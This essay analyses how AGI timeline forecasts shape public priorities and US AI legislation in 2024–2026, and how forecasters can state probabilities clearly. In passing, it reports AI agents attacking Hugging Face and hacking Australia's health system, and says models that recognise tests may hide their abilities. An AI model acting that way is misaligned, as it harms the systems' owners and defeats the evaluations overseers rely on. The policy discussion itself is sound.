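How high a priority voters give AI regulation matters more to a politician seeking re-election than how many voters support it. In a hypothetical example, 70% of 100,000 voters favour an AI law, but only 2% of those supporters would vote against a legislator for blocking it. A legislator who blocks it loses 1,400 votes. If campaigners raise support to 75%, the loss rises to 1,500. If they instead keep support at 70% but raise the share of supporters who would vote on the issue from 2% to 6%, the loss rises to 4,200.

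Warnings may therefore have more effect on how much people care about AI regulation than on whether they support it. Navigator Research found that the share naming AI as a priority rose from 11% in August to 16% in September and 21% in early October. Coxon resigned and company leaders called for a slowdown during those weeks, so warnings may have contributed. But people were also learning more about the Hugging Face attack, and candidates were campaigning against data centres.

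Opposition to data centres is a poor measure of concern about AGI. Exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. People who thought AI did more harm than good also opposed having a data centre nearby. But earlier CBS polling had found that people worried about the effects on the environment and local resources. A candidate can satisfy those voters by moving the data centre to another county, which would not slow AI development.

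*From catastrophic to concrete*, a think-tank paper written with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, argues that warnings of extinction haven't led to sustained public campaigning. It suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. A predicted date might help people who underestimate exponential growth, because the forecaster has already done the extrapolation. It is less likely to help with the other two problems, and a close date could make people more eager to avoid the subject.

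An experiment could test separately whether the expected date of a danger changes support for regulation and whether it changes the priority people give AI. Researchers could describe the same danger of losing control of AI to every participant, varying only whether experts expect it by 2028, 2035 or 2060. They could then ask about support for mandatory testing and a pause, and where AI ranks among the issues that decide people's votes. For a good chance of detecting a three-point change in support, they would need about 4,400 people in each group, roughly seven times as many as Menon and Zhang had. They should also survey the same people again a few months later, because an effect that fades within a week is unlikely to change an election.

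## Timeline claims in fights over AI legislation

Legislators often hear the same forecast from people who want opposite laws. Some argue that because AGI is near, Congress must impose binding rules on AGI developers now, while others argue that Congress must avoid anything that would let China win. People who think AGI is far away also disagree. Some call new rules premature, while others want to regulate the harm AI is already doing.

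None of these conclusions follows from the timing alone.

| Timing | Conclusion | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is near | Bind developers now | Developers would otherwise build something dangerous, and a law can take effect in time |
| AGI is near | Do nothing that lets China win | The first country to build AGI could control it, and rules would cost the United States its lead |
| AGI is far away | Rules are premature | Legislators will write better rules later and will still have time to do so |
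| AGI is far away | Regulate present harms | Legislators have little time for AI, and rules against catastrophe would use it up |

Amodei (2026) accepts parts of both near-term arguments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he asks for a law limiting how fast AI can improve itself, but he thinks that stopping development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

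### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut down their models, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

In September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom supporting the legislation. They warned that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as helping people make biological weapons.

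Opponents used both arguments that assume AGI is distant. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told Wiener he was concentrating on hypothetical dangers and neglecting demonstrable ones such as deepfakes and discrimination. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, raised objections that didn't depend on a timeline. He wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make the rules.

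Newsom's comments most resembled Lofgren's. Twelve days before his decision, he told a technology conference that he had to separate demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and couldn't "solve for everything". He vetoed the bill on 29 September. In the previous month, he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI, many of them about present problems such as deepfakes.

But Newsom's main objection was that a rule based on a model's size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous. A forecast of AGI by 2027 wouldn't have addressed that objection. He didn't base the veto on a long timeline, and he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

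Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, a milder law that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The delay mattered much more to people with short timelines. For someone who in 2024 expected AGI by the end of 2027, it took up almost a third of the remaining time.

### Attempts to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. (Overriding state laws in this way is called preemption.) Dario Amodei argued against the provision in the New York Times, writing that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill without noticing the provision, also opposed it because, she said, nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.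 Her argument from uncertainty is safer than Amodei's short timeline, because it still holds if AI hasn't changed the world in two years.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz pushed a version that would have kept states with heavy AI rules from sharing in $500 million of funding. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast (Scalise, 2025). That count exaggerates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once he was certain to lose. The decisive change came when Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned a compromise she had reached with Cruz. In a statement that didn't mention AGI, she said the compromise's wording could let technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives".

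Sam Altman and other executives had testified at a Senate hearing that May. In *A live look at the Senate AI hearing*, an observer who worries about AI catastrophe counted almost no mentions of it and complained that nearly everyone was using the race with China to dismiss every concern except jobs.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. Trump posted that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". House leaders dropped the attempt in December, after Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors objected. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to sue states over burdensome AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order can't block states (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

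Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) notes that the order asked for a federal law that would leave state rules on child safety alone. In March 2026, the White House and House Republicans hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. They evidently thought child safety was the obstacle to winning a majority.

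By June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published another offer, a draft bill that would stop states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, the largest developers would have to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and hire licensed auditors every six months. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from causes such as an AI-assisted weapon, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the sponsors seem to have thought that protection against catastrophe could now win votes.

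Both sides of the preemption fight appeal to the speed of AI. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in May that differing state laws could disrupt innovation at a "very critical" time for American competitiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). In December Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, opposed the three-year freeze by telling a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If AGI arrives in 2028, a freeze that starts in 2027 would prevent states from regulating AI for the whole period that matters most.

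Trahan has since moved towards Fiefia's position. In November she called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, wanted large developers to write safety plans and report dangerous incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, but only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. She said New York was building on California's framework while the federal government lagged behind, a reason that does not depend on AGI arriving soon.

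The opposition spent its money after the legislature had voted. In November 2025, the political fund Leading the Future chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. The fund had more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Its leaders said that laws like his would "open the door for China to win" the race for AI leadership. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

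Hashim's *The AI midterms have already begun* described the congressional campaigns of Bores and Wiener as a test of whether candidates who campaign on AI safety are defeated by technology money or attract grassroots support. But the spending can also deter legislation without defeating anyone. A legislator in another state who sees the sums involved may decide not to introduce a similar bill, and that decision won't appear in any voting record.

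Brockman later asked for something stricter than the RAISE Act. On 30 November 2026, he and Altman wrote that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds" should require proof of sufficient safeguards (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). They wanted shared standards so that cautious companies wouldn't fall behind careless ones. This position may be consistent with opposing state laws, but it weakens the claim that such rules would let China win the race.

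### Congress in the autumn of 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they didn't ask for a stop or a pause, and Fortune (2026) found their wording careful and slightly vague.

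The signers' request named no date, but Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought it unmistakably showed that many of them expected automated AI research to speed up soon and were terrified of the result. That inference is reasonable, and it suggests that a group can communicate a short timeline without giving a date that could prove wrong.

Congress paid closer attention in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, for democratic governments and industry to control the pace together, and for coordination with China alongside export controls. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him within hours.

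Party leaders disagreed about how Congress should respond to alarm over AI. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said, "If Trump does not act, Congress must," according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he also called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

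Neither Johnson nor Trump said that AGI was near. The argument about China doesn't depend on a timeline, because a politician only has to believe that AI is valuable and that rules would slow Americans down. The full version, in which AGI is imminent and the first country to build it wins, is more closely associated with Leopold Aschenbrenner and the commission that proposed an AGI Manhattan Project. Members of Congress are therefore likely to make the argument about China even if forecasters who worry about strengthening it don't publish short timelines.

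On 11 September, a group of House Democrats led by Sam Liccardo demanded that the House stay in session until it passed AI safeguards, but the House left for the midterm campaign the following week. The group imagined a future history, probably written by AI, called "Why Congress Slept", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails* (2026).

Geoffrey Hinton gave legislators the clearest deadline. After he spoke at Senator Bernie Sanders's closed briefing on 16 September, reporters asked him how long Congress had to act. "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He explained that predictions of when superintelligence would arrive had shortened from 30 or 50 years to only a few. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*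 (Stan, 2026) had listed Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, among the other speakers, so the audience was also due to hear about a past incident.

Sanders invited both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026). Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species would be worth taking seriously, an argument based on the size of the danger rather than its date. He had also asked the Senate to pass his own bill to keep AI agents from escaping human control, which required unanimous consent, but Rand Paul objected.

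On the day of Hinton's briefing, a coalition of advocacy groups including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards, independent audits and protection for stronger state laws. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. They called the risks catastrophic and "plausibly existential" but didn't forecast when AGI would arrive. Omitting a forecast was probably wise, since members of such a broad coalition could agree about Hugging Face without agreeing about AGI.

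A week later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, but the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it "long odds" in a Republican Congress. The Senate and House versions both went to committee.

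On 29 September, Trump and six leading technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei considers its measures similar to his proposal for independent evaluators. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and Trump promised on the same day never to "stifle" AI. He had called talk of an AI takeover a hoax two weeks earlier, so the companies' willingness to sign probably did more to bring about the accord than any forecast of AGI.

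After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Schumer said that his party would investigate the chipmaker Nvidia and the administration's chip exports, and Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas Democrats would issue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports promises to investigate AI companies, data centres and surveillance. Most of these plans would be reasonable even if AGI were decades away. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take subjects away from them.

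In a Senate speech on 2 December, reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), Sanders again invoked a short timeline, saying most scientists believed that AI smarter than people "could happen in the very near future". "Could" makes the claim hard to disprove, but respondents to the largest survey of AI researchers, from 2023, gave machines only a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. Sanders also admitted that his critics might be right and said he would "rather be safe than sorry", an argument that can hold even if such AI takes longer to arrive.

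### What moved votes

The record of fights over AI legislation contains many timeline forecasts but little evidence that they changed decisions. A forecast's appearance in a hearing, letter or speech doesn't show that it changed anyone's vote. Stronger evidence would be a legislator who changed position and gave the forecast as the reason, or a bill that appeared only after the forecast and addressed the same danger.

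Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have caused it. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was already working on a bill about "catastrophic risks" in July, according to *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* in The Indian Express. Obernolte and Trahan's audits date from June.

Incidents have influenced AI legislation more visibly than timeline claims have. Days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. In September, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the same attack when they announced a bill on tracking and controlling AI agents. Each pair consists of a Democrat and a Republican, whereas almost everyone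 at Hinton's briefing was a Democrat.

In his December speech, Sanders also mentioned an OpenAI agent's hack of Australia's health care system, which the Australian prime minister had revealed in September. According to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*, he quoted the British prime minister's statement that November had brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. Sanders had wanted a ban before either disclosure could have influenced him much, so these references are better evidence of how he tries to persuade colleagues than of why he wants a ban.

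Coxon's warning prompted a burst of activity that the attack alone had not. Within days, Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, had asked for a special session on AI, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, had called for urgent talks with China on safeguards. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, thought that most politicians had never heard directly from a researcher before. This is the strongest evidence that a short timeline can influence politicians. But Coxon had also given up a job and accused two companies of recklessness, and his audience had just read about Hugging Face. It is hard to say how much less attention he would have received with a warning of "within twenty years".

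As a rough comparison, forecasters and company leaders were already publicizing short timelines in 2025, yet Congress passed no law against catastrophic AI risk that year. Legislators took similar forecasts much more seriously after the attack. The attack alone may explain the change, but the forecasts could also have mattered, because legislators who had never heard them might have treated the attack as an ordinary security failure.

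Child safety has the strongest record with votes, since Blackburn cited it when she helped defeat the 2025 moratorium. Josh Hawley's GUARD Act, which would restrict AI companions for children, had 12 co-sponsors from both parties. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes most AI regulation, judged it the AI bill most likely to become law. Hawley's bill on evaluating advanced AI, written with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, focused much more on superintelligence. The two senators were still pressing leaders for a vote on it in September 2026, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

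The arguments are often about jobs, and people dispute the timing there too. Hawley said Congress couldn't let American jobs come second to AI. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) replied that the likelihood of AI soon replacing workers was "overblown" and that his bills would waste resources needed to keep America ahead. The article thus combines a long timeline with an appeal to the race against China, although the race is somewhat less urgent if the timeline is long.

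The White House also responded more to what AI could already do than to forecasts. It considered requiring companies to get clearance before releasing advanced models after seeing how quickly Anthropic's Mythos might help people exploit security flaws. The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser, compared the idea to approving new medicines. The administration, which disliked regulation, later settled for a voluntary review, so even a demonstrated capability had a limited effect on its policy.

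### When the date passes

Suppose Congress adopts the rules in the June draft in early 2027 because members expect AGI by the end of 2028. Both the audits and the freeze on state laws would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. If AGI hasn't arrived by early 2030, opponents of renewal will quote the 2028 forecast, and the audits may lapse just before they are needed. If AGI arrives in 2035, Eli Lifland's median forecast as of January 2026, the audits would have ended about five years before it.

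A permanent law would avoid the renewal vote but could still lose its funding or supporters. Amodei described something similar in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), writing that some people who raised the alarm in 2023 and 2024 had demanded extreme measures without enough evidence, and that a backlash was "inevitable". If he is right, an unpopular law that outlives its justification could make the next one harder to pass.

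Legislators can instead tie duties to something other than a year.

| Proposal | Trigger | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train a model | Safety plan, ability to shut down, possible lawsuits |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Annual revenue above $500 million and one of the most powerful models | Safety plan and an audit every six months |
| Sanders–Casar bill | At least 10²⁵ calculations, adjusted yearly | Pause until a new department has staff and rules |
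| Amodei's proposal | Each new frontier model | A wait of 60 to 90 days before it can help improve later models |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Each successive level of capability | Proof that safeguards are sufficient |

Only the last of these triggers depends directly on what a model can do. Computing power is easier to measure, but it becomes a worse guide as methods improve. Suppose developers need only a third as many calculations each year to reach a given ability. Matching a model that took 10²⁶ calculations in 2024 would then take about 10²⁵ in 2026, well below SB 1047's threshold. The yearly adjustment described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) would help with that problem.

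A trigger also can't settle a disagreement about timing if it has already been met. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so the Sanders–Casar pause would cover today's leading developers from the start. A senator who thinks AGI is decades away would have to accept the restrictions immediately. If they began only when a model could run an AI research project without human help, the same senator could vote for them believing they wouldn't take effect for years.

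Amodei's proposed waiting period would slow development more if new models arrived faster. A 60-day wait takes up a third of the time between models that arrive every six months, but all of it if they arrive every two months. The wait would therefore have the greatest effect if AI really were speeding up its own improvement. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days and that Amodei would exempt safety work from the legally required one. The law would need a good definition of a new model, or companies could avoid the wait by repeatedly updating an old one.

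Somebody also has to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic reversed itself on its own research-speed threshold between August and November, which shows how open to dispute that decision can be. Models that recognise tests may also hide what they can do. Another Obernolte–Trahan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary restrict a developer whose conduct created an "imminent catastrophic risk". Legislators wouldn't have to agree on a date, but the secretary would have to judge what counts as imminent, probably over objections from the company and the White House.

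Triggers don't remove the need to prepare early. If an intelligence explosion took only a few months, a government that started hiring inspectors after a model crossed the threshold would probably be too late. Congress would have to fund the inspectors while many members still doubted they would be needed, and a forecast might help persuade those members. LawAI, a legal research organisation, proposes "radical optionality", under which governments build up their ability to act on AI through measures that do little to hinder innovation. Training inspectors could qualify, since they could examine today's models for cyberattack risks even if AGI took another twenty years.

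## Stating forecasts as probability distributions or as dates

Most careful forecasters have a probability distribution in mind for when AGI will arrive, with the chance spread over many possible dates. If they state only one date, they leave out most of that distribution.

### What a single date hides

Suppose a forecaster in January 2027 thinks the time until AGI follows a lognormal distribution with a median of four years and a sigma of 0.8. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the waiting time itself has an early peak and a long tail. Sigma sets the width of the bell curve, and with these values about two-thirds of the probability lies between 1.8 and 8.9 years.

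The mode, or most likely moment, is the median multiplied by e^(−σ²). The mean, or average, is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2).

| Summary | Years from January 2027 | Date | Chance that AGI has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2.1 | Early 2029 | 21% |
| Median | 4.0 | Start of 2031 | 50% |
| Mean | 5.5 | Mid-2032 | 66% |
| 90th percentile | 11.2 | Early 2038 | 90% |

The forecaster could honestly give any of the first three dates when asked for one. The most likely year is 2029, but at only 17% it is barely more likely than 2028 (15%) or 2030 (14%). There is a 64% chance that 2029 ends without AGI, so a headline announcing "AGI in 2029" would usually look wrong even if the forecast was sound.

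If 2029 ended without AGI and the forecaster had learned nothing else, her median should move from the start of 2031 to late 2032. A newspaper might report that she had pushed back her date by nearly two years, although she hadn't changed her mind about anything.

*AI 2027* took this risk by putting a modal year in its title. One of its writers later argued in an online discussion that the choice was fine as long as the year fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the team was open about it. In the lognormal example, 2029 passes that test, but so would a year at the 15th percentile, which would have an 85% chance of ending without AGI.

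Another participant explained why the final date in a detailed scenario tends to be too early to use as a forecast. Someone who expects a project to take six months may estimate only four when she writes out every step, because she can't schedule delays she hasn't foreseen. A critic in the same discussion would have preferred a title with a year between 2028 and 2030, so that the scenario stayed relevant for longer.

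### Broad timelines

In 2026 a philosopher who studies existential risk urged people to stop choosing between short and long timelines and adopt "broad timelines" instead. He thought well-informed people disagreed too much for anyone to justify a narrow range. He also pointed out that forecasters with a reputation for short timelines have wide distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top experts at almost everything then peaked in 2028, but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by that point. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. (His group's November forecast is much earlier.)

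The philosopher imagined explaining that distribution to a clever policymaker. The policymaker would conclude that the forecaster had no idea, since AGI could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now. The philosopher thought "no idea" was a better summary than "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five years. He also thought people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

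His own median for AI that transforms the world was 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. He wanted governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival, but suspected that people who already work on AI risk were neglecting slow projects. If a book takes five years to have an effect, and there is a one-in-five chance that such AI comes first, the book still keeps 80% of its expected value. He also warned that by 2035 there might be different leading companies, a different supply of chips and two new presidential terms, so plans that depend on today's officials may not last.

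One commenter agreed with much of this but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. The commenter argued that each person working on the problem matters more now because there are few of them, and that the near future is easier to plan for because less will have changed. The commenter also thought that AGI would be more dangerous if it came early, and that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less likely to be useful if it comes early.

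This argument is about where to put effort, and someone with a broad distribution can accept it. In the lognormal example, AGI has a 36% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. If an hour of work does twice as much good in that case as otherwise, 53% of its expected benefit comes from the possibility that AGI arrives by then. A researcher could sensibly work towards a 2029 deadline while believing that AGI probably won't arrive by that date. But if she tells the public her working deadline, people will take it for her forecast. The claim that short-timeline work stays useful is also more convincing for methods of testing models than for a campaign built around a particular year.

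### "By 2029" and "if no slowdown"

A forecaster can avoid the problem of the modal year by giving the chance that AGI arrives before a deadline, such as "20% by 2029". That forecast won't look foolish if the deadline passes without AGI. But it needs careful wording, because in the lognormal example the chance is 19% if "by 2029" means before the year begins and 36% if it means before the year ends.

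Probabilities tied to deadlines are also easier to use. If a treaty would take three years to negotiate from January 2027, the same forecast gives a 36% chance that AGI arrives before the treaty is ready, a figure that a negotiator could not work out from the median or modal year.

The conditions attached to a forecast can change it more than the choice of deadline does. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 60% if nobody slows development and 10% if governments do, and thinks there is a 40% chance that they will. Her overall probability is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 40%. She can truthfully say that AGI will probably arrive by then if there is no slowdown, and also that it probably won't overall. If a reporter drops the condition from her first statement, readers will think she considers AGI by the end of 2028 probable, when she gives it a 40% chance.

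Publishing all three numbers would prevent this and show legislators how much difference she expects a slowdown to make. The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, so a reader who wanted to know what would actually happen would also need the group's estimate of how likely a slowdown was.

### How readers take ranges and probability words

Forecasters may fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In one text, participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read only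 that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in the source. The vague statement lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. On the BBC website, a range around the unemployment rate made the figure seem less certain without measurably reducing trust in it or in the statisticians.

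Those figures described the present, and people might react differently to a forecast. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, first got broadly similar results with a Covid-19 statistic shown to 10,519 people in 12 countries. They then showed 2,309 British adults either that week's average daily deaths or a projection of 591 deaths a day for the following week. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 to the projection didn't measurably reduce trust in the number or its source. Saying only that there was "some uncertainty" did reduce trust in the number. None of the formats increased trust. However, they cite an earlier study in which a range for future Covid deaths reduced people's trust in scientists.

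Kokotajlo's "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" resembles the vague statement that did worst in these experiments. But a projection of next week's deaths is very different from a forecast of AGI. The top of the Covid range was about three times the bottom, whereas the middle 80% of the lognormal example runs from 1.4 to 11.2 years, an eightfold difference. Readers may not notice such differences in width, though. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, it hardly changed how uncertain participants thought the figure was.

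Probability words have a different problem, which is that readers may take them to be less extreme than the writer intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" to mean a chance above 90% and "unlikely" to mean one below 33%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a survey that collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from the reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. In all 25 samples, their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the great majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%.

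Printing the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", helped in every country. For the most extreme words, it doubled the share of interpretations that matched the IPCC's definitions. Giving readers a separate list of definitions isn't enough. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which people misjudged the terms even with such a list.

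Another remedy is to define probability words as people already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) developed a method for doing this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. Definitions derived from American responses fitted about 40% of British and Australian readings, compared with 26% for the IPCC's definitions, so most readings still didn't fit.

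A forecaster who calls AGI "likely" by 2028 can't know whether a reader will take that to mean 55% or 90%. Readers also tend to interpret such words as closer to 50% than the forecaster meant, which makes high probabilities seem lower and small ones seem higher. Someone who calls an AI takeover next year "very unlikely", meaning 2%, may therefore alarm people more than she intended.

### Misread hurricane cones

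Forecasters could draw the distribution instead, as America's National Hurricane Center does with its "cone of uncertainty". The cone widens along the storm's expected path, and in 2004 it had a thin black line down the middle. The storm's centre stays inside the cone only about two-thirds of the time.

Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida*, examined the case of Hurricane Charley in August 2004. For more than a day, the center line on the forecast map ran through Tampa Bay. The storm then turned and struck about 70 miles to the south, in Charlotte County, which had been inside the cone for four days. Many people there hadn't evacuated. In a later government survey, about half of those who had stayed in that part of Florida said they would have left if the storm had seemed to be coming straight for them. Broad and colleagues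 found many signs that people had concentrated on the line, but they don't claim that the graphic caused anyone to stay.

The line is like a median date, and removing it may not help much. When the weather service invited comments on a version without the line, one person mentally connected the remaining dots and "made a track". Of the 962 people who responded, 540 preferred to keep the line, though they had chosen to respond and so weren't typical of the public. Readers of an AGI forecast without a headline date may likewise work one out, as Eliezer Yudkowsky's critics did from his tweet about kindergarten.

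People also misread the cone itself. FOX 13's *Study finds the public misunderstands ‘cone of uncertainty’* reports a survey of more than 2,800 people in which 44% wrongly thought the cone showed the storm's size and 40% thought it showed where damage would occur. Researchers at Florida State University found that the first mistake was hard to correct even with an updated graphic. Someone who sees a range of 2028 to 2038 for AGI could similarly think the range shows how long the change will take.

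Drawing many possible storm tracks instead of a cone avoids some of these errors. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, compared the two displays in three experiments, the first with 179 students. People could mistake the cone's width for the storm's size, while separate tracks gave them a better sense of the probabilities. But when judging a particular place, they could give too much weight to a single track. The equivalent for AGI would be several scenarios set in, say, 2028, 2031 and 2038. Readers would probably remember the most frightening one, but they would at least know there were others.

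### How "might" became an "18-month warning"

Reporters and social media users rewrite a forecast before most people see it. Freedom Bunker's article on Geoffrey Hinton's trip to Dublin shows most of the steps that turned Paul Christiano's warning into a deadline. The October version comes from an earlier interview.

| Version | Event | Time | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano in October | AI that people would struggle to defeat if it wanted to escape | Six to 18 months | "Real chance" |
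| Christiano's lecture, 9 November | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" |
| Hinton, 11 November | "This stuff" | 18 months | "Might" |
| Social media post, 13 November | AI outsmarts humanity | "As short as 18 months" | "Might" |
| Headline | None | 18 months | "Warning" |

The 18-month figure may have begun as the far end of Christiano's October range, though Hinton could have heard it in the lectures or in conversation. The headline omitted both the event the figure referred to and the word "might". The social media post also changed Hinton's earlier statement that AI might become smarter than people within ten years, and had him saying that "we have 10 years" until it does.

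If AI hasn't taken over by May 2028, eighteen months after the lecture, critics can say that the warning failed, even though nobody who made or repeated it gave a probability and Christiano's three years won't be over until November 2029. Christiano had given probabilities elsewhere, including a chance of about one in three that superintelligence would exist within a year. Anyone writing the headline could have used those numbers but didn't, so publishing a probability doesn't guarantee that others will repeat it.

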